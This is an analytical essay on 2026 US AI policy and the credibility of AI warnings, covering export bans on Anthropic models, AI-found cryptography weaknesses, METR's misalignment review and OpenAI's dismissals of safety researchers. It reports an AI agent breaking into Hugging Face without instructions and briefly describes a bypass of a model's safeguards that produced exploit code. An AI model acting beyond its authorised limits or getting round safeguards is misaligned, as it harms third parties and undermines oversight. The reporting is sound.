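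The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. That draft gave the government 90 days with a model, which the signed order cut to 30. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey called the cut "a minor win for the tech industry and its advocates, like David Sacks". Cooksey used to be counsel to Vice President JD Vance, so he may well know who wanted the change, but his remark is not evidence that Sacks brought it about.

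Anthropic's part in the order is better documented, though mainly in the company's own account. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach behind the order. That work would have started about April 21, two weeks after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. The law firm King & Spalding also notes, in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, that the order followed heightened attention to what frontier models could do in cybersecurity. The claim that Mythos could break into software therefore very probably shaped the order, but nothing in its text suggests that the claim about extinction did.

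The White House was uneasy about the order. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, it denied conducting oversight of AI models, saying that "that level of government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it could not ignore national security risks.

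### The June 12 letter

After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatening civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including US citizens.

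Reporters who saw the letter described its reasoning differently. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story carried by iTnews, reports that he warned of an "unacceptable risk" that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts are accurate, because Lutnick named a kind of risk that the law recognises but gave no facts to show that these models posed it.

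The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds for Lutnick's ban: an export rule on military intelligence and a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the military rule applies to particular countries, while the ban applied to foreigners from every country. Lutnick also did not explain which military uses the models made possible.

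Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* report further reasons given by unnamed officials. Each reason calls for a different remedy.

| Reason for the ban | Who gave it | What would remove the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries | Lutnick, in the letter | Keeping those users out |
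| People could get round Fable 5's safeguards | Officials, to Fox Business | A better filter |
| The government's own security systems were not ready | An official, to Axios | Strengthening those systems, perhaps within weeks |
| Anthropic had not taken the government's concerns seriously | An official, to Fox Business | A more cooperative company |

A source close to Anthropic disputed the last reason. The source said that officials had asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix a problem.

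The way the ban ended is best explained by the dispute over the filter and Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models. On June 26 Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and referred to its promise to work with the government on standards and releases. Washington lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again on July 1. Chinese spies' interest in the models had presumably not declined over the previous three weeks, though a better filter hinders them too.

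Officials told Fox Business that the bypass opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic answered that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker ones. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic was an interested party, but officials published nothing as specific in reply. On June 18, a group of lawmakers asked the Commerce Department for the factual basis for the decision (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). A month later, the Commerce official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

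Anthropic's warnings probably made the ban more likely, but the evidence is thin. A Washington policy expert told Fox Business that the administration will be tough on a company that leads the conversation on AI safety and then seems reluctant to deal with a safety concern. The immediate trigger was Amazon's finding, on which both sides agree.

The legal dispute was over whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that this applies to a chatbot, because the user never sees the model's parameters. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model by distillation, which requires only the model's answers. But the rules exempt finished programs, even though skilled people can work backwards from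 them to something like their source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government, calling its legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

A Biden-era rule would have added model parameters to the list of controlled exports. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, saying it "stifled American innovation". In June 2026, the same administration needed to control a model quickly and had to improvise a way to do it.

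### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day Lutnick eased the ban on Mythos 5, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a few organisations vetted by the federal government. According to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, the company did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI acknowledged the government's influence, saying that it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default" but that cooperating was the best route to wider access.

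RANE also warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. RANE was using the usual argument for building faster against an administration that regularly makes that argument itself.

The system was still voluntary on paper, but OpenAI knew that two weeks earlier Anthropic had declined a request to hold back its models and then lost the right to offer them to foreigners. Few companies would treat the next request as optional. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that Trump's order had really created an involuntary licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agreed, calling the framework voluntary "in name only".

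The administration reportedly finished that framework in early August but did not publish it. On October 13, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal journal *Lawfare*, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Under a published licensing law, a developer would at least know what it had to prove. Because this framework is secret, a rival or a voter cannot tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already called the approach a "shadow AI policy" in June.

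### "HOAX"

Trump attacked the wider warnings about AI in six social media posts on September 14, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said only China was happy about it.

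That day Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump promised the audience over Huang's phone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

Trump was suspicious of the industry's leaders, asking why they would call for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". But if the rules really would ruin the companies, their support for the rules is a better reason to believe them than to suspect them. Sacks is also suspicious of the companies, but because he thinks the rules would protect them from competition. The two arguments conflict, since the same rules can hardly both bankrupt Anthropic and entrench it.

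Trump had already revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the warnings did not turn him against regulation. But his language changed in September. Basu notes that Trump now grouped fear of AI with climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia, and treated it as an attack on his legacy. His posts are good evidence of how he wanted his supporters to see the warnings, but weaker evidence of what the government would do, because federal staff were already testing some companies' models, as ABC News pointed out later that month.

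### Can a model be a security matter and the warning a hoax?

The order banning foreigners from using Fable 5 and Trump's posts can be read as consistent, because they concerned different risks. The officials behind the ban were worried about misuse, while Trump's posts were mainly about loss of control. Someone may think it quite likely that Chinese spies would use a model to break into American networks, and almost impossible that the model would attack anybody on its own.

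Trump's actual words fit less well. "All other things bad" would include the cyberattacks his own order was meant to prevent. In the same set of posts, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, so he evidently thought there was something to stop. It would be unfair to read too much into this, since people often write loosely on social media, and Trump does so more than most.

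A more serious weakness of the comparison with dynamite is that AI agents can act without being told to. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so, using the kind of skill that had alarmed officials in June. A government that considers this skill dangerous enough to withdraw a model in one evening has accepted half of the argument about loss of control. It can still reject the other half by arguing that owners will keep control of their agents, or that escaped agents could do only limited damage. Narayanan and Kapoor make a case of this kind, whereas Trump dismissed the fear as a hoax.

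Anthropic faced a similar charge of inconsistency. In June it objected that the government had overreacted, and in September its chief executive said publicly that AI might escape human control. Those positions are compatible too, because a company can fear what models will do in two years and still think that one minor bypass is no reason to recall a product. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to establish a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

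### What Anthropic asked Congress for

Four months later, on October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which showed the public the process the company had in mind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and some state laws would be overridden. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

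The court requirement would have prevented a repeat of June, when Lutnick withdrew two products by letter and published no evidence. But its "imminent" standard is hard to reconcile with the danger Amodei describes, which grows with each generation of models. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of disaster over ten years, spread evenly over 20 new models. Each release then carries a risk of about 0.5%. The government could not persuade a judge that any one of them was about to cause a catastrophe, so all 20 would go on sale.

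The bill also puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas Sam Altman had told the Security Council that the developer should bear it. Under the leaked bill, Anthropic would mostly have kept deciding for itself how much to slow down.

Licensing evaluators matters because it can make them answerable to the government rather than to the companies they evaluate. An unlicensed evaluator who hopes a company will hire them again has a reason to overlook problems. A bill that leaves out licences therefore needs another safeguard, such as having the government assign evaluators to companies.

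Anthropic could reasonably have defended proposing a weaker bill. AFP's report *'I am the hoax buster'* (RTL Today, 2026) had described Congress as apparently deadlocked on AI, and the president was calling the danger a hoax. A stricter bill might have failed, even though most Americans tell pollsters they want mandatory safety standards, and a weak law could still have improved on the secret framework. But Anthropic could have said openly that it was proposing less than it thought necessary. Because it circulated the bill in confidence, readers learned of the gap between its warnings and its proposal from a leak. This is the strongest evidence so far for those who suspect that the company wants credit for the warning without bearing the burden of the remedy, although an ordinary political compromise also looks like this halfway through.

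Circulating a bill, unlike giving a speech, is a documented attempt at influence. In this case, the critics can also show an effect. After the leak, Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Paris and Beijing

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

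The Paris commitments require very little of anyone who believed what the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Security Council in September. The phrase "where appropriate" lets each company test everything, nothing, or anything in between, depending on how much danger it expects, so companies that disagree about the danger can all sign. That flexibility was probably necessary to get so many signatories. The alerts could still be useful, since a company that hears promptly about another's escaped agents can check its own.

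The day before Trump's posts, RTL Today reports, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article calling AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". He warned that foreign powers could use it to threaten social order, and singled out Claude Mythos and OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5-Cyber for their hacking abilities. Like Lutnick's letter, Chen's article presented the other country's use of a powerful model as the danger.

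In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on AI risk. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

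The essay fits badly with Trump's suggestion that fear of AI serves only China. Beijing might be glad to see Americans slow down, and an official journal is an easy place to encourage them. A sceptic in Washington should look at what China requires of its own companies. China proposed an export ban on malware-generating AI in October, but the proposal came before the essay and dealt with misuse, so it is not evidence that Chinese officials were acting on a fear of losing control. Limits on how fast Chinese companies may automate their own AI research would be much better evidence.

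## Whether outsiders can check the claim

A government can ask to test a model before its release, but most people have to rely on the developer's description. The best proof of a danger is often dangerous to publish. If a company claims that its model can take over hospital computers, it could prove this by publishing the exploit, but then criminals could use it too. The company therefore publishes a summary, and readers have to decide whether to trust it.

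The secrecy around an ordinary software flaw can end within months, once users have installed the fix. A weakness in encryption is harder to handle, because replacing encryption across the internet takes years.

### The cryptography statement of December 2026

When a customer logs in to her bank, her browser relies on a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to undo without a secret key. RSA, a method from 1978, depends (as far as anyone knows) on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. Elliptic-curve cryptography, which is newer and more efficient, depends on a different problem. Bitcoin uses it to confirm that a coin's owner has approved a payment. A large enough quantum computer could defeat both methods. Nobody has built one, but in 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements known as post-quantum standards.

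On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the notice, which mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies and described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026).

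| Question | Answer in the joint statement |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Researchers at each company, separately, while testing unreleased models |
| When? | "In recent months"; the companies withhold the exact dates |
| What is wrong? | The underlying mathematics, which has always had these weaknesses |
| Which algorithms have them? | No answer |
| How does an attack work? | The companies withhold their methods |
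| Are NIST's post-quantum standards safe? | The findings do not affect them |
| How urgent is the danger? | The weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" |
| What are the companies doing? | Restricting access to the findings, and switching their own systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now |

The companies wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, they also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is reasonable, but the companies also want to keep doing this research.

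The companies' reassurance could be true for two reasons. An attack might need so much computing power that nobody can carry it out yet, in which case the public is safe until somebody improves it. Or an attack might already be practical but known only to the companies and a few governments, and the public is safe until somebody leaks or rediscovers it. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government has explained whether the flaws merely weaken the affected standards or break them completely.

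The word "broken" adds to the confusion, because cryptographers call a scheme broken if any attack on it is meaningfully faster than it should be. The best attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve, a common size, should take about 2^128 steps. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take about ten trillion years. If a new method reduced the work to 2^100 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the attack would still take about 40,000 years at that speed. At 2^64 steps, it would take 18 seconds. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), Bruce Schneier wrote on December 3 that a reliable source had told him that P-256, a widely used curve, was broken, but that he did not know the details and that they mattered.

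### What official confirmation adds

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed the main point before the companies did. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. He declined to name them, but said there was no immediate threat and that people generally "should not worry about their bank account security".

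Earlier that week Anthropic had published papers on a theoretical quantum attack on some of the replacement standards, and many people mistakenly assumed that the NSA was referring to those. Whitehouse said the secret discovery was "not in the same ballpark". The security researcher Steven Bellovin writes in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the published attack has little practical importance because it would need a quantum computer larger than the universe.

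Official confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or badly misunderstood their result, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the danger. The NCSC learned of the discovery through classified channels from its American partner, the NSA. Its confirmation is a second check if British mathematicians then worked through the method themselves, but adds little if they relied on the NSA's check. When asked who had made the discovery and why its details were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA.

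The agencies have no model to sell, but they have other aims. Both had been pressing slow organisations to change their encryption, and Whitehouse used the discovery to insist that the British deadlines "aren't optional", though he did not bring them forward. The most important British systems still have until the end of 2030, which suggests that the NCSC does not expect current encryption to collapse next year. Some companies are moving faster. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, brought its deadline forward from 2029 to 2027.

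American officials seemed to contradict themselves. On the day of the NSA's notice about a "significant threat", the NSA and two other US bodies jointly announced that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Bellovin's explanation of whom the NSA protects suggests how both could be true. Spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them decades later. Bellovin is not very worried about someone reading his Amazon purchases in 2101, but the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, so an attack that becomes practical in 2050 is already a problem for those secrets.

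Specialists meanwhile tried to work out the secret from official hints. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda concluded from the NSA's recommendations that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Another cryptographer, Nadim Kobeissi, objected that the NSA had dropped P-256, one such curve, from its approved list years earlier, so its absence was poor evidence of a new attack. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported, citing two unnamed people, that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

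If these guesses are right, the secrecy hid the weak algorithm more from ordinary users than from skilled attackers, who can read the same hints. The method itself is better hidden, though attackers now know it exists.

### Bitcoin and the headlines

On the evening of December 2, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X that he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". When asked what was affected, he answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." When asked whether RSA-2048 had been cracked, he wrote, "There are things worse than that," but later deleted the reply. By about two in the morning he was telling people, "We're not doomed".

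Torpey (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* that Bitcoin fell by as much as 14% overnight, from about $59,300 to about $50,900. The cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours. Prince's posts were only one possible cause. Traders were also reading the government's warnings and seeing coins move out of four wallets untouched since about 2010. Forced sales by people who had borrowed to invest probably made the fall worse. The price is therefore a poor measure of the danger. There was also no public evidence that the discoveries affected the mathematics Bitcoin uses.

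The companies' statement on December 5 did little to calm the market. The Rupture Brief reports that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin owners mainly want to know whether elliptic curves are affected and how long their coins will be safe. The companies answered neither question in the statement.

Outlets emphasized different parts of that statement in their headlines. Engadget chose *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption* (MacDonald, 2026), while CyberScoop led with the companies' assurance that there was no immediate threat. Fortune stressed the urgency with *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026). All three headlines are accurate, but readers who saw only one would come away with quite different impressions depending on which one they saw.

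Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem*, fears that the next warning could be as dire as it sounds and that fewer people will believe it. Most of the exaggeration this time came from people filling a gap that the companies and the government had left, but insiders contributed too. On November 30, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

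### Proving an attack without publishing it

Anthropic handled an earlier discovery differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and on a reduced version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company could publish them safely.

Even among published attacks, some are easier to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anthropic could send people the code and let them see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result is a subtle speedup, which nobody can confirm by watching a program succeed. A computer-checked proof would help, but a human expert would still have to check that it proved the right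 statement.

A company could demonstrate a complete attack without revealing its method. Independent cryptographers could create a new pair of keys, publish the public one and destroy the private one. If the company then produced a valid signature that should require the private key, the attack works. This test would reveal which algorithm was weak, and the company couldn't perform it if the attack were still too slow to run. If so, the company could show the method to a few outside cryptographers in confidence and let them publish their verdict.

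The company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its research paper now and the paper itself in a few years. Anyone could then confirm that the text had not changed, but this would not show that the mathematics was correct. Anthropic and OpenAI announced none of these checks in their joint statement and set no date for publishing their methods.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside evaluators face a similar problem when they examine a whole company instead of one attack. On October 20, 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July.

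METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of their safeguards or alignment training. It described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

An editor could accurately summarise this as "Outside evaluator agrees Anthropic's AI is low-risk" or as "Evaluator calls Anthropic's safety report 'far from adequate'". Both invented headlines leave out the reason for the verdict, which is the most useful part. Similarly, a doctor might tell a patient that a growth is probably harmless because it is small, but that the scan was too blurred to rule out cancer. She can reasonably go home without panicking, but she should want a better scan before the growth gets bigger.

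METR's reassurance therefore weakens as models improve. The models it reviewed were already excellent at some tasks, including writing exploits, so METR presumably meant limits on what a misaligned model could do alone and unnoticed. If those limits disappear, safety will depend on the alignment training and safeguards that METR did not rely on.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured and could not have known it. This is a good argument for giving evaluators private access, but the public still has to trust METR's account of what the examples showed.

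### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

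The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still break the rules by handing over a protected document. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what information the researchers shared, whether OpenAI had authorised them to share it, and how the company treated similar breaches that had nothing to do with safety.

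The dismissals could weaken outside checks even if OpenAI was entirely justified, because employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator have a new reason to say less. Less than a month earlier, Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators access much like that of OpenAI's staff. Clear written rules on what staff may share with evaluators would make that promise easier to believe.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

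Companies and officials may leave out their doubts because they expect that admitting them would reduce people's trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, *PNAS*, 2020). Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only the estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and others read a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower.

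People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A range such as "between 52% and 71%" may suggest careful measurement, while "it could be higher or lower" doesn't tell readers how far off the figure could be.

The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to be candid about AI, but it does not apply directly to AI warnings. Most of these figures described things that somebody had already measured, whereas a forecast of extinction has no comparable data behind it, so a precise range could make a guess look like a measurement. The sources of the figures also had much less to gain from them than an AI company has from a warning about its own product.

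### Rewriting "this model is too dangerous to release"

Imagine that a company announces, "This model is too dangerous to release." Nobody can check the sentence, because it does not specify what the model can do, to whom, or compared with what. A checkable version, with invented figures, might run:

> Given the source code and three attempts, our model wrote a working exploit for 62 of 100 recently repaired flaws in server software, so its true success rate is probably between 52% and 71%. The best model on sale managed 20, and existing automated tools managed 4. Nobody was defending the test machines, and the exploits do not work on fully updated ones. Only the software's maintainers and a government laboratory will have access for 90 days. We think there is a 60% chance that a general release today would cause a serious attack within a year that would not otherwise happen. That figure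 is our judgement, and we profit when people think our models are powerful. If the laboratory repeats the test and gets fewer than 50 exploits, we have overstated the model's skill. If an equally capable model goes on general sale and no serious attack follows within a year, our forecast was probably too high.

People with different doubts can now look for different evidence. Someone who suspects the skill is exaggerated can wait for the laboratory's result. Someone who trusts good defences can ask how many hospitals run fully updated servers. A security firm can object that the company set up the older tools badly. The AI Security Institute's report on Claude Mythos already did part of this by giving the task, the success rate and the state of the defences.

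Secrecy limits the approach. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI could not have described the task without naming the weak algorithm, but they could have said whether anyone could carry out the attack with today's computers, how sure they were, and when they expected to publish.

The longer version also takes about 40 seconds to read, because it has more than 150 words where the original has seven. Most people would instead see only a headline, perhaps "60% chance of AI attack", which leaves out the 90 days, the updates and the comparison. A company could reduce the damage by writing its own short version, such as "For 90 days, only maintainers and government testers may use our model, because it breaks into outdated servers three times as often as any model on sale." This 27-word version still links the danger to the skill that causes it.

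No known experiment has compared a vague AI warning with a checkable one, so it is only a plausible guess that the longer, checkable version works better. Its admission that "we profit" might even backfire. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The admission is honest, but it does not replace the laboratory's test.

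A fair experiment would compare how well people tell sound warnings from exaggerated ones when the warnings are vague and when they are checkable. Measuring trust alone would not be enough, since a good liar can also win trust. Researchers could show people a mixture of these warnings and give them time to look up the evidence.
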